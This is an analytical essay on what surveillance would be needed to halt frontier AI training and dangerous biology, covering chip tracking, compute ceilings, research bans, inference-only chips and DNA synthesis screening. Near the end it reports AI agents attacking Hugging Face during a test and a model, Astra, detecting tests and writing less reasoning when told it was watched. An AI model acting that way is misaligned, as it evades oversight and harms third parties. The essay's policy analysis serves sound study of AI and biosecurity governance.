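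To enforce these limits, governments would first have to find the chips that already exist. Intelligence agencies and police would combine sales records, compulsory reporting, electricity use, tip-offs and surprise inspections. Inspectors would also follow each new chip from the factory to a monitored data centre. Scher and colleagues reject tracking only new chips, which would be easier and would soon cover most of the world's stock, because the danger depends on how many chips stay hidden, however small their share of the total.

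Inside the data centres, inspectors would check whether the chips were training models or only running them (inference). At first they would need continuous physical access to the chips, but tamper-resistant devices built into the hardware might later do some of the checking. If no available check is good enough, Article VII of the version of the treaty on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* would require owners to switch off the chips and inspectors to keep confirming that they were off. The treaty's agency could also restrict the speed of the connections between chips to help inspectors distinguish inference from training.

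The last set of rules would ban research into making general-purpose AI more capable and into methods that would defeat the inspections, such as training one model across many scattered sites. Narrow applications such as self-driving cars would be exempt. Inspectors would compare each approved training run with a list of permitted methods, since an unfamiliar method would suggest that somebody had done forbidden research.

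### Why chips are the easiest input to watch

Better AI comes from more compute, more data and better methods. People can copy data and methods in seconds, but compute requires chips, which very few companies can make. Production can take more than a thousand steps and as many as 500 specialised chemicals, according to OECD figures in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026). A single Dutch company, ASML, makes the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits. Fithian, the economist Barry Eichengreen and the philosopher Wesley Holliday write in Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible* that each machine ships in containers on 20 trucks and three cargo planes, and that its mirrors come from one German firm, Zeiss. A sale worth $400 million is also much easier to trace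 than one worth $40,000, according to *ai breakout time a mechanism for an enforceable ai pause*.

Advanced packaging plants, which join processors and memory into one unit, would be better places for inspectors than processor factories. Almost everything an inspector saw there would be AI hardware, whereas a processor factory would mostly be making parts for other products. According to *Measured from the feed* (2026), the four largest designers of AI chips used about 90 per cent of the world's advanced packaging capacity in 2025 and about 90 per cent of its high-bandwidth memory, but only about 12 per cent of its advanced processor production.

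Frontier training is also easy to detect once the chips are running. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so 100,000 of them need up to 70 megawatts before cooling, about as much as 60,000 American homes. Power companies would notice a site like that, and satellites could photograph it. Sixteen H100s need about 11 kilowatts, no more than a home charger for an electric car. Electricity use can therefore reveal a frontier laboratory but not a cluster slightly over the draft's limit.

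For smaller clusters, governments would depend on paperwork. Fithian expects a good paper trail, because companies declare expensive equipment to the tax authorities to claim deductions. Smugglers and secret state projects wouldn't leave this trail, since they don't claim deductions. *We need a hardware moratorium now* argues instead that data centres are easy to hide and chip factories are not, so governments should stop the production of advanced chips. Both may be right about different sizes of data centre, since Fithian has in mind sites with 100,000 chips, and a few hundred would be much easier to hide.

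### A fixed ceiling does not hold capability still

A fixed limit on training compute allows more capable models as training methods improve. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 every year. The lowest estimate is close to the rate Carlsmith used.

If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of r each year, a government that wants to hold capability at its original level must divide the ceiling by r^t after t years. The table applies this to the draft's ceiling and shows how long 16 H100s, the largest cluster anyone could keep unmonitored, would take to reach it at half speed.

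| Time since the start | Ceiling needed if r = 3 | Time on 16 H100s | Ceiling needed if r = 60 | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10^24 | 4 years | 10^24 | 4 years |
| Two years | 1.1 × 10^23 | 5 months | 2.8 × 10^20 | 10 hours |
| Five years | 4.1 × 10^21 | 6 days | 1.3 × 10^15 | Under a second |

Even at the slow rate, the ceiling would have to fall by a factor of 243 in five years. After a little more than four years, it would drop below 10^22 operations, the level below which the draft requires no approval. At the fast rate, this would take less than 14 months. The last entry in the table implies training a capable model in under a second, which nobody will do, so progress at 60 times a year could not last for five years, but two years of it could still ruin a treaty.

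Progress also comes in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced the compute needed by a factor of about 7.2 on its own, according to an estimate that Scher and colleagues cite. That is nearly two years of progress at the slow rate. Inspectors would have time to lower the limits if progress were steady, but another idea like the transformer might come without warning.

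Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could extend the monitoring to household computers if better training methods made that necessary, and think it would be wrong even if they could. Such methods are still far off, according to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. The largest successful training run on scattered hardware reached only about 0.1 per cent of frontier scale, and even that used specialised AI chips. The post also cites an estimate from *Plan A* that training one frontier model on ordinary devices would take between 5 and 10 per cent of the world's phones and computers. *Plan A* is the AI Futures Project's proposal for a temporary pause by the United States and China, as Semafor reported.

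This is good evidence that a treaty signed now could leave ordinary devices alone, but weaker evidence about a treaty that lasts for decades. After five years of progress at the slow rate, the same model would need 0.02 to 0.04 per cent of the world's devices. That is still millions of machines, which somebody would probably notice, but the number would keep falling by two-thirds each year.

### Why research has to be watched too

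Scher and colleagues therefore want to restrict research as well as compute, although they say restricting research is normally a bad idea. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) examines how governments could tell whether researchers were obeying, but leaves open which research to prohibit.

Small experiments would be the hardest to monitor. Scher cites a study by Barnett of the new methods behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that about half took less computing capacity than eight H100s to develop, or around 10^21 operations in total. Scher knows of no way to find every cluster that size in the world. The draft would also permit such experiments, since it leaves clusters of up to 16 H100s unmonitored and allows training runs below 10^22 operations without approval. Inspectors could therefore meet all the draft's inspection requirements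 at data centres and still miss half of the work that makes the ceiling obsolete.

An idea that works in a small experiment often fails in a large one, so engineers have to test promising methods at a larger scale. Several of the most important innovations also help more at some scales than at others. Someone working in secret on eight chips could collect ideas without knowing which would matter for a frontier model. Nobody outside the AI companies knows how much this shortage of compute slows research, and studies disagree.

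The second scarce input is skill. Estimates of how many people would need to be monitored range from thousands, covering technical staff at frontier companies, to tens of millions, covering every software engineer and every employee of an AI chip company. Scher considers tens of thousands reasonable. A government could regularly interview that many people, but monitoring tens of millions would be mass surveillance of an entire profession.

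Most researchers would probably stop if the work became a crime. Scher guesses that effort on frontier research would fall to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level, but calls the figure speculative. If effort fell to 10 per cent and the rate of progress fell in proportion, a threefold yearly gain would shrink to about 12 per cent a year. Over five years, the ceiling would then have to fall by a factor of 1.7 instead of 243. A research ban would therefore not need to catch everyone to be useful, provided that people, rather than AI systems, still did most of the research.

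That last condition may not hold for long. AI companies are trying to automate research, and Scher thinks AI systems may be doing much of it, perhaps all, by the time a treaty takes effect. An AI system that does research is easy to copy and much harder to detect than a human researcher, especially if it can run on a home computer. But few people would object to inspectors monitoring all of an AI's work.

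### Twenty-eight ways to watch

Scher lists 28 mechanisms that might reveal or prevent forbidden research. They cover three kinds of violator: a government with a secret project, an established company that mostly obeys the law, and a rogue academic with little money. The table places his four groups of mechanisms on the ladder from machines to people.

| What the mechanisms target | Number | Examples | Who or what comes under observation |
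|---|---|---|---|
| Declared chips | 5 | Checking training runs for new methods, allowing chips to run only approved models | Machines, and in one case the content of what models are doing for their users |
| Declared high-risk organisations | 12 | Resident auditors, automated review of code, monitoring software on employees' computers | Sites and professionals, with two checks on chip design and manufacture |
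| Covert projects | 8 | Rewards for whistleblowers, interviews, search warrants, sting operations | Professionals, officials and people close to them |
| The spread of dangerous AI and methods | 3 | Preventing the development of AI able to do AI research, keeping algorithms from spreading | Information, which anyone with a computer can hold |

Many of the mechanisms for declared organisations have precedents in other industries. The American nuclear regulator has kept full-time inspectors at every nuclear power plant since 1978. Companies and government agencies already install software that logs what employees do on work computers, although letting foreign inspectors oversee it would be new. Using an AI to review code might be less intrusive, because it could read everything and report only apparent violations to the inspectors. The AI would have to be hard to fool, and inspectors would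 need proof that it had checked all the code. A company could also ask at least five employees from different divisions to sign statements that no forbidden research was going on, so hiding such research would require several people to lie.

Detecting hidden projects requires methods more like those of police and spies. Scher informally weighs the cost of these methods against their usefulness and ranks whistleblowers first. America's Securities and Exchange Commission pays informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. A treaty could offer similar rewards, as well as asylum for an informant's family. He Jiankui's foreign confidants kept quiet about his gene-edited babies, but nobody had offered them a reward or a protected way to report him.

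Inspectors could also interview researchers, with an official from each researcher's country present. An international judge, appointed with the host country's consent, could authorise searches of homes, files and computers. Scher includes lie detectors, although scientists have not established that they work for screening. He thinks even a weak signal could justify a closer look, but a test that often fails would make suspects of innocent people when inspectors use it on tens of thousands of researchers.

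Scher warns that some of the 28 items on the list are not ready and that others may prove undesirable. Five are not really ways of checking. For example, world leaders could announce that joining a secret project is a serious offence even under orders, which would discourage people from joining but would not reveal anything. The list sets out possibilities, so a treaty would not need every item.

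This list includes people mainly because inspectors cannot detect small experiments by looking at machines. They can find a large training run that way, but to find an experiment on eight chips, they have to ask researchers what they are working on, read their code, or hope that a colleague reports them.

### The closing window

Barnett argues that if governments wait until the danger is clearer before they build this monitoring, restraint may require far more intrusion or may no longer be possible. His main reason is that a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but can then run on a few.

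Once a dangerous model exists, inspectors have to find every cluster large enough to run a copy, instead of just those large enough to train one. If the model took 100,000 chips to train and eight to run, inspectors would have to look for clusters 12,500 times smaller. Clusters of eight chips would also be legal under the draft treaty, which leaves anything up to 16 H100s unmonitored. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) also concludes that restrictions on training matter less once dangerous systems exist, and that governments would have to concentrate on inference.

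A government could destroy every copy it had of a model and still be unable to prove this to a rival, because a copy is easy to hide. The files of the largest openly available models total about one terabyte, which fits on a pocket-sized drive.

Barnett's broad definition of dangerous models includes any that could directly cause a catastrophe, any that could substantially help to develop such a model, and any that someone could modify to do either. An AI that could automate AI research would therefore count even if it were harmless in itself. Companies would have strong reasons to build one, because it would be valuable and its danger less obvious.

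Barnett lists fifteen ways in which governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, and judges five almost impossible to reverse: continued algorithmic progress, new methods that need much less compute, and the development, release or autonomous operation of dangerous models. Nobody can erase a training method from people's memories or delete every copy of a file that thousands have downloaded. Problems with hardware are mostly easier to reverse. Governments could still find and collect many scattered chips, though he expects this to be difficult, and a government that refused to admit inspectors could change its mind.

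Responses to these problems tend to extend the monitoring. If developers learned to train a model across many small clusters, governments could limit the memory of unmonitored clusters or lower their permitted size, but would then have more owners to inspect. They could also ask internet providers to look for suspicious patterns of data transfer, which would mean examining the traffic of people who own no AI chips.

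Barnett therefore recommends that governments act soon to keep restraint possible, which he thinks would cost relatively little. His case resembles Bostrom's argument for building a surveillance system in advance and keeping it mostly switched off, but his system is much less threatening because a register of large chip clusters cannot show what citizens say at home. The register would still give governments new powers before they had agreed that a halt was necessary.

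Waiting could also have advantages. Engineers are still developing the devices that would monitor chips, and a treaty signed in five years could use better ones. Those may or may not make up for the extra chips and better training methods. But a government can also improve its monitoring equipment after signing a treaty, and it cannot get rid of a dangerous model that has already spread.

The draft treaty lets existing models keep running because its drafters do not consider them catastrophically dangerous. That assumption was harder to make by the autumn of 2026. Nautilus reports that AI agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without their developers intending it, and that the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had called for regulation to slow the training of new models. The attack was not a catastrophe by Barnett's standard, but a limit on future training would not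 have stopped it because it came from models that were already running.

### Chips that run models but cannot train them

Inspectors have to watch so closely because the same chip can both run a model and train one. In early October 2026, more than two dozen researchers, including Fithian and Holliday, published a working paper proposing a "hardwired pause", in which factories would stop producing chips that can train new frontier models and make inference-only chips instead. These would run existing models efficiently but restrict some of the operations that training needs. Factories could also design them to run only models that had passed safety tests.

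The plan proposes a pause of about ten years. It assumes that the United States and China want one as long as each can check on the other. Inspectors would have to register existing chips and verify how their owners used them until enough inference-only chips were available. Owners would then gradually retire the old ones. Scientists who needed to train models could use internationally governed "scientific preserves", where they would declare their work openly.

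Chips tied to a single model already exist. Network World's *AMD to buy Taalas, maker of model-specific AI chips for enterprise inference* reports that the Canadian company Taalas builds a trained model's weights permanently into the chip, which makes the model faster and cheaper to run, and that the chip company AMD has agreed to buy Taalas. The analysts it quotes doubt that most businesses will want such chips, because the hardware becomes obsolete along with the model. Taalas can change the model by altering two layers of the chip, but only before the chip leaves the factory.

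A pause would largely remove that objection, since no new frontier models would make the chips obsolete. But the same inflexibility could become a safety problem, because owners might have to replace the chips to correct a dangerous flaw in an approved model. Chips that accept any approved model would avoid this, but inspectors would then have to trust the mechanism that checks for approval.

If the plan worked, surveillance could decrease as the old chips disappeared. Inspectors would no longer have to examine what every data centre was doing, because most of the hardware would be unable to do anything forbidden. They would mainly watch the factories and the remaining training chips, so monitoring would shift back from sites and professionals towards machines.

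The pause would be most vulnerable during the transition, because the existing training chips would still work. Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday concede in Mint that countries might not keep up the pause without a sufficiently complete census of those chips. They also warn that the companies with approved models could become privileged monopolists unless governments regulated them.

Fithian is reassured by how much hardware and time a worthwhile violation would take. He says anyone trying to go well beyond Astra would need hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years, and would have to pretend the whole time to be doing something else. He adds that all of China has less AI hardware than OpenAI.

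The argument is convincing for the first few years, but algorithmic progress weakens it over ten. If training efficiency triples every year, the compute needed to match Astra would fall by a factor of 59,049 in a decade, so a task that takes 100,000 chips today would take two. If restrictions cut the yearly gain to 12 per cent, the same task would still need more than 30,000 chips. The proposal therefore makes the length of the pause depend on how fast training becomes more efficient. Inference-only chips would help to slow that improvement by leaving researchers with less hardware for experiments. But if half of all innovations take fewer than eight H100s, a fairly small stock of unregistered chips could keep the research going. A ten-year hardwired pause would probably still need some restrictions on researchers.

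### Could inspectors find what was hidden?

Many critics accept that frontier AI is dangerous and doubt only that anyone could enforce a halt. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for stopping AI or verifying a treaty, and identifies detecting hidden computing capacity as the deciding problem. It also lists where each detection measure could fail.

How hard it is to catch violations depends on where a treaty sets its limit. About 64 H100s running at half speed for a year would exceed the draft treaty's ceiling of 10^24 operations. They would have cost about $2 million in 2025 and would fit in a small room. Matching Astra in a year with current methods would take roughly 42,000. Inspectors could easily miss a minor violation, but it would produce a model weaker than several that people can already download, so the low ceiling gives inspectors a margin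 for error. If training methods became three times as efficient each year, matching Astra would take only about 170 chips in five years, and most of that margin would be gone.

Inspectors also need to know what the chips they have found are doing. According to *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, being confident that chips supposedly running a model were not secretly training one would require at least one of three demanding measures to work. These include wiping the chips' memory every few minutes and accounting for more than 95 per cent of their computation. The paper reports no known prototype that met any of these standards. Until one does, a treaty between rivals who distrust each other would depend on inspectors living on site or on switching the chips off. Designs that could prove compliance while revealing little else are still at an early stage.

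AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* is more optimistic. Inspectors could start with the jobs that use the most compute and check whether they were research on new capabilities. They could also limit how long AI agents work without supervision. These checks would miss small projects, but a slowdown can tolerate more evasion than a complete halt. If a government discovers a violation late, it has lost some time, but the agreement can still serve its purpose.

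Other critics think the frontier is too vague a target. The AI writer Nathan Lambert has argued on ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* that nobody can measure it. The draft treaty avoids this difficulty by counting operations, which an inspector can estimate from the number of chips and how long they run. But the count only approximates capability, and it becomes less accurate as methods improve. Jungpil Hahn, of the National University of Singapore, called a global pause "structurally unlikely" in response to a June 2026 report by Anthropic on AI that designs its own successors. That judgement is partly about whether rival states would have reasons to cheat, and monitoring devices cannot remove those reasons.

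The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't* argues for giving up on a halt and controlling the most dangerous uses of AI instead. It cites a June 2026 US government order that forced Anthropic to suspend its most capable models. Anthropic could comply only by disabling them for everybody, and it pointed out that rival systems had the same weakness that had prompted the order. The example shows that a government achieves little by restraining one company, but it is poor evidence against a treaty that would restrain all of them.

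Controlling uses would spare most researchers and let the technology advance, but it might not reduce surveillance. A government that permits dangerous models but forbids dangerous uses of them has to monitor inference wherever the models run. Large companies could do some of this monitoring on their own servers. If people could run equally capable models on their own machines, the government would have to monitor those machines too.

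## What would have to be monitored to hold back dangerous biology?

A laboratory able to alter a virus may be harder for inspectors to find than a frontier AI laboratory with its warehouse of chips, because it may fill only one room and use incubators, refrigerators and pipettes that hospitals and universities also buy. Scientists have published the genomes of many dangerous viruses so that others can design tests and vaccines, and these files are tiny. The genome of the virus behind Covid-19 has about 30,000 letters and fits into less than 10 kilobytes. The largest open AI models take up about 100 million times as much space.

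Someone watching biological research can learn little about its purpose. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) built a synthetic Ebola virus to test treatments faster, and a visitor watching the lab work could not have told that project from a hostile one. Because the same techniques serve both purposes, governments can't ban them without losing medicines, and have to look for points where dangerous work differs visibly from the rest.

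The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington, spent several months with partners assessing more than 200 such points. According to IFP's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), the best is the purchase of synthetic DNA, because nearly every way of engineering a pandemic pathogen needs it and an order shows what the buyer wants and who they are. The table gives the legal position on this and four other checks in late 2026.

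| Check | People or firms under observation | United States | European Union | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNA orders | Suppliers and their customers | Condition of federal life-science funding, in full force from October 2027 | Proposed in the Biotech Act | Guidance only, since 2024 |
| Benchtop DNA machines | Makers and users | Same condition, for new machines | Part of the same proposal | Same guidance |
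| Laboratories | Holders of listed pathogens | Compulsory registration under a 2002 law | Notification under safety directives, with security left to member states | Notification to the Home Office under a 2001 law |
| Staff | People with access to listed pathogens | Compulsory FBI check | Left to member states | Police can demand names, and ministers can bar individuals |
| Wastewater | Everyone on a sewer, without names | No federal requirement | 2024 directive, due in national law by July 2027 | No general requirement |

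### Screening DNA orders

Companies make DNA to order and post it to customers. Suppliers that screen orders compare them with a list of sequences linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins, and check that the customer has a legitimate reason to want the DNA. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* recounts how somebody bought a fragment of smallpox DNA in 2006 without being adequately vetted. Leading suppliers later agreed to screen voluntarily, but many others still don't. IFP had a short fragment of the Ebola genome delivered to a shared office and was asked no questions. Nobody is known to have built a biological weapon from synthetic DNA.

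Software for checking sequences is free. Checking customers costs more, because somebody has to look up their publications and employers. IFP cites a study in which this cost $14.04 per customer with a human reviewer and $1.18 with help from AI, which was at least as accurate. It also cites a British estimate that compulsory screening would bring £3.50 in benefits for every £1 spent, a net gain of £150 million a year, which implies spending about £60 million a year. The cost estimate is more reliable than the benefit estimate, which depends on a guess about how many pandemics screening would prevent.

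IFP and the biosecurity expert Rocco Casagrande modelled an attacker who tries to buy DNA. Raising the share of suppliers that screen orders from 10 to 20 per cent made little difference, but protection improved rapidly above 50 or 60 per cent. IFP aims for 80 per cent of suppliers to screen and 90 per cent to recognise dangerous orders in realistic tests. If an attacker picks a supplier at random and screening suppliers catch 90 per cent of dangerous orders, the chance of being caught is 72 per cent (0.8 × 0.9) when 80 per cent of suppliers screen, and 18 per cent when only 20 per cent do.

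An attacker who knows which suppliers don't screen will choose one of them. IFP therefore wants to keep attackers guessing, and compares screening to hidden transmitters in cars, which reduced thefts in American cities although fewer than 2 per cent of cars had one. The comparison overstates what screening can do. Car thieves can be deterred, but some of the people who concern Bostrom would accept death, and in IFP's own model screening gives almost no protection when coverage is low.

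The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes a White House policy, issued on 5 November 2026, that requires scientists with federal life-science funding to buy DNA from certified "Adherent Suppliers". These suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more letters, verify customers and keep records for at least eight years. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will test the screening software, which must report flagged orders to authorities such as the FBI. Violators can lose their funding for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against a whole institution.

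Certification tests suppliers instead of relying on their own assurances, but it conflicts with IFP's advice. Scientists have to know which suppliers are certified, and anyone else with that information can work out which are not. A law that applied to every supplier would remove the conflict.

Private buyers are the largest gap. About 25 per cent of American research on human pathogens has no federal funding, according to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*. Two bills in Congress would extend the screening requirement to private sales. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, also objected that the policy leaves shorter pieces of DNA unscreened, as 王 (2026) reports in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*. In the same article, Drew Endy of Stanford welcomed the move to verified screening but doubted that NIST would get enough money for its role.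 In June 2026, scientists, technologists and former officials called for compulsory screening in an *Open Letter* (2026) published by GEN, a biotechnology magazine.

Other countries matter because attackers can order from abroad. Of roughly 200 suppliers of gene-length DNA, IFP places 33 per cent in China, 25 per cent in the United States and 11 per cent in the EU. Even perfect compliance in the United States and the EU would cover little more than a third of suppliers. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* reports that, under British guidance, suppliers should verify every customer and update the information every 18 months. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* points out that France has added synthetic DNA to its list of controlled biological materials but has not told suppliers how to screen.

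### How to check an order without reading it

A DNA order can reveal a company's unpublished drug, so customers don't want outsiders to read it. Governments worry that the list of dangerous sequences could guide an attacker. Cryptography can protect both the orders and the list. SecureDNA, a free system that does this, is listed in a catalogue of screening tools from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security.

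The supplier's software cuts the order into short overlapping pieces. It turns each piece x into a number H(x) with a function that is easy to compute but very hard to reverse. It then picks a secret random number r and sends out H(x)^r, which looks random to anyone who doesn't know r. An outside server raises that number to the power of its own secret key k and returns H(x)^(rk). The supplier's software can then remove the effect of r, which leaves H(x)^k.

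The database stores each dangerous piece h in the same form, as H(h)^k. If H(x)^k equals one of these entries, the order contains that piece. This hides the order from the outside server and the list from the supplier. The calculations use a form of arithmetic in which nobody can feasibly work out k from the results, and several servers can each hold part of k so that no single one could decode the database. The developers have tried the system on 67 million letters of DNA made by suppliers in the United States, Europe and China.

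The privacy is limited because the supplier still knows what it is making and for whom, and must question the customer after a match. Matches can also be false. The maker of another tool in the catalogue claims a false-positive rate below 2 per cent, which could still mean investigating up to 2,000 of every 100,000 harmless orders.

The list can also miss new designs. In October 2025, researchers reported in *Science* that some proteins redesigned by AI could evade screening software in computer tests. They had not shown that the proteins would be harmful, and screening companies issued fixes before publication, according to the Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable*. Somebody will have to keep paying for such fixes as design tools improve.

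### Machines on the laboratory bench

A benchtop synthesiser prints DNA inside the laboratory, so no DNA supplier sees an order. Under the new American policy, the machine may run only jobs that a verified screener has authorised. This is more intrusive than screening purchases, because it checks what scientists do with equipment they already own.

It applies only to new machines. The government encourages manufacturers to buy back or exchange old ones but doesn't require it, and Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins told *Science* that machines already in use could still be misused. Some laboratories also keep their machines off the internet for security. IFP argues that cryptographic screening could work even on offline machines, and wants independent certification of each machine's security. In June 2026, IFP knew of nobody who worked full-time on securing these machines. Bostrom's alternative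 of selling DNA only as a service would be easier to police, but researchers would lose the speed that makes the machines attractive.

### Laboratories and the people in them

American organisations that keep a federally listed pathogen must register, secure it and admit inspectors. Only a few hundred organisations are registered. British and European rules on hazardous or genetically modified microbes cover many more laboratories, but regulators wrote most of those rules to prevent accidents. Laboratories bear most of the expense in guards, paperwork and delayed experiments, and the total is hard to calculate.

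A register contains only the laboratories that come forward. In late 2022 a local building inspector in Reedley, California, noticed a garden hose running into a supposedly empty warehouse. The warehouse held an unlicensed laboratory with hundreds of mice and containers labelled with the names of pathogens. Homeland Security News Wire's *Enhancing Border Biosecurity in the Age of AI-Enabled Biology* attributes America's record of intercepting such hazards more to luck than to design, and adds that border agents have no standard procedure for identifying suspicious samples. Licensing every biology laboratory would close part of this gap, but it would also bring thousands of harmless laboratories under inspection.

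Background checks go further into private life. Before Americans can handle a listed pathogen, the FBI checks for things like serious criminal convictions and links to terrorism. For the most dangerous agents, employers must also assess a person's reliability and keep reassessing it. The anthrax letters of 2001 show why such checks are needed. They infected 22 people and killed five, and decontaminating postal buildings cost over $200 million. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, an army scientist with years of authorised access, although he died before any trial.

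Background checks are unlikely to find people with very rare motives. Suppose 10,000 people have access to dangerous pathogens and, as Bostrom roughly guesses, one person in a million would destroy civilisation if they could. The expected number of such people among the 10,000 is 0.01. A check that wrongly failed 1 per cent of applicants would exclude about 100 innocent scientists, and there would usually be nobody to catch. Checks are better at finding more common problems, such as a violent record or a grievance.

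Bostrom thinks screening laboratory staff would be most useful just after a dangerous discovery, while using it still takes special equipment and training. Screening applicants to the few laboratories involved could then noticeably lower the risk for several years, though the protection would weaken as more people learned the skills.

### Looking for pathogens in sewage

Infected people shed viruses and bacteria that collect in sewers. In 2022 British scientists found poliovirus in London's sewage before any doctor had reported a case of paralysis, and health officials offered children in the city extra vaccine. Most sewage-monitoring programmes test for a few known diseases. Finding an unknown one is slower and more expensive, because scientists have to sequence all the genetic material in a sample and look for unfamiliar sequences that are becoming more common.

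The CDC's national sewage-monitoring network, which covers well over 100 million people, cost about $125 million a year in 2025, when the White House proposed cutting most of its budget. That is about 37 cents per American, compared with the $140 per person that Bostrom assumed for a year of continuous monitoring. Sewage sampling covers a whole population, as mass surveillance does, but a sample from a large treatment plant cannot identify individuals. A sample from a single building could come much closer to identifying someone, so privacy depends on where officials collect samples.

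Wastewater monitoring detects a pathogen only after people are infected, so it can't prevent an attack, but it can shorten the delay before a response. If infections double every three days, an outbreak found ten days earlier is about a tenth of the size. Early warning would be especially valuable against a pathogen that spread for months before causing illness.

### Mirror life, a halt before the technology exists

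Many of life's molecules come in two forms that are mirror images, like a pair of gloves. Living things build their proteins from left-handed parts and their DNA from right-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would be built from the opposite forms. Nobody has made one, and leading experts think one is at least a decade away.

In December 2024, 38 scientists, including two Nobel laureates, warned in *Science* that nobody should create mirror bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in ordinary bacteria, unless strong evidence showed them to be safe. They also asked funders to refuse to support the attempt. Immune systems recognise many germs by the shape of their molecules, and might largely fail to notice a mirror bacterium. The viruses and other predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check might fail too. Such an organism could then infect people, animals and plants, and spread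 unchecked through the environment. Kate Adamala, one of the 38, had earlier worked towards a mirror cell herself but gave it up.

Scientists discussed the warning at the Institut Pasteur in Paris in June 2025 and in Manchester that September. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium the same year, and the July 2026 US policy on dangerous research denies federal funding for work on mirror organisms. Neither the recommendation nor the policy binds private laboratories worldwide.

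Some scientists think a ban would be premature. Andrew Ellington, a biochemist at the University of Texas, compared it to outlawing the transistor for fear of cybercrime thirty years later. Others doubt that a mirror bacterium could find enough food, since most nutrients have the wrong handedness for it. The scientists who issued the warning reply that some nutrients have no handedness and could sustain it. Ting Zhu, whose laboratory in China makes mirror-image enzymes, argued in *Nature* that fear of an organism that is still a distant prospect should not stop research on mirror molecules. The body breaks down mirror molecules slowly, which could make them long-lasting drugs.

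The scientists who issued the warning also want to keep the drugs, so the practical dispute is about where to stop. At Manchester, scientists disagreed about the mirror ribosome, the machine that would assemble mirror proteins. It would make useful molecules much cheaper to produce, but building it would also be one of the largest steps towards a living mirror cell. Banning only the finished organism would delay almost no benefits, but would leave little work between permitted research and a mirror cell. Banning the ribosome too would keep research further from that point, but medicine might lose a useful tool.

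A halt to work on mirror bacteria is unusually easy to monitor at this stage. Few laboratories have the skill to make them, those laboratories depend on public grants and specialised materials, and no industry relies on the organism. Funders and suppliers could therefore watch nearly all the relevant work without monitoring anyone else. Later scientists can lift the ban if the warning proves mistaken, but nobody could recall a mirror bacterium that had escaped.

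### Where targeted monitoring would stop being enough

Targeted checks protect people well against attackers who are few, unskilled or impatient, but they are weak against many capable attackers. If a share s of dangerous attempts gets past the checks and n groups try independently, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − (1 − s)^n. If screening met IFP's targets, s would be 0.28, so a single group would have a 28 per cent chance of getting through, and the chance that at least one of ten groups would get through is 96 per cent. Keeping the chance for ten groups below 1 per cent would require the checks to miss no more than about one attempt in a thousand.

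Further checks lower s, but by less than you would get by multiplying their separate effects, because a trusted scientist in a licensed laboratory can pass several at once. Gronvall also points out that people can alter organisms without synthesising DNA from scratch. Lack of skill currently keeps n small, but IFP expects AI to let many more people carry out advanced laboratory work. It regards screening as a way to gain time while others build defences such as vaccines and protective equipment.

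Bostrom's case for watching individuals would begin to apply if the necessary skill became common, inspectors had no scarce material or service left to control, and one release could kill so many people that even a rare failure would be intolerable. Inspectors still have something to control today, because gene-length DNA is hard to make at home. If that became easy, governments could first try to monitor the millions of people with biological training. They would need to watch everybody only if attackers needed no training either.

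## Can AI be slowed by rules on a few companies?

Only a handful of companies train frontier AI, so a government could limit them, or they could limit themselves, without inspecting anyone else's computers. But in 2023 three leaders of OpenAI, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever, wrote in *Governance of superintelligence* that stopping superintelligence would require "something like a global surveillance regime", and that even this might fail. By the end of 2026 two of the three were asking for limits on superintelligence.

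### Two open letters

An open letter in March 2023 asked for a six-month pause in AI training, but no AI laboratory stopped training in response. Neither Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, nor Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, signed it. Amodei now explains that models then could not act coherently in the world or carry out serious deception or cyberattacks, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*. Some AI ethics researchers, including Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender, opposed the letter because they thought it neglected existing misuse of AI.

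In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the first letter, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. The statement did not lead to a ban. It also set no limit on compute and named no inspector, so a company could keep training larger models without clearly violating it.

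### What the companies paused in 2026

OpenAI's first pause came after its own agents attacked Hugging Face during a test in July. In August it stopped training its flagship model, Astra, for a little more than two weeks, and it held back its largest planned training run for longer. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* gives 28 August as the date that run restarted, but The Indian Express reported in mid-September that it was still on hold. OpenAI began releasing Astra in early September.

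The pause gave OpenAI time to improve its security but did not establish that its model, Astra, was safe. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, reports that about half the time, Astra detected that somebody was testing it. When testers told it that someone was reading its written reasoning, it wrote much less. The testers told OpenAI they could not judge whether Astra was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway.

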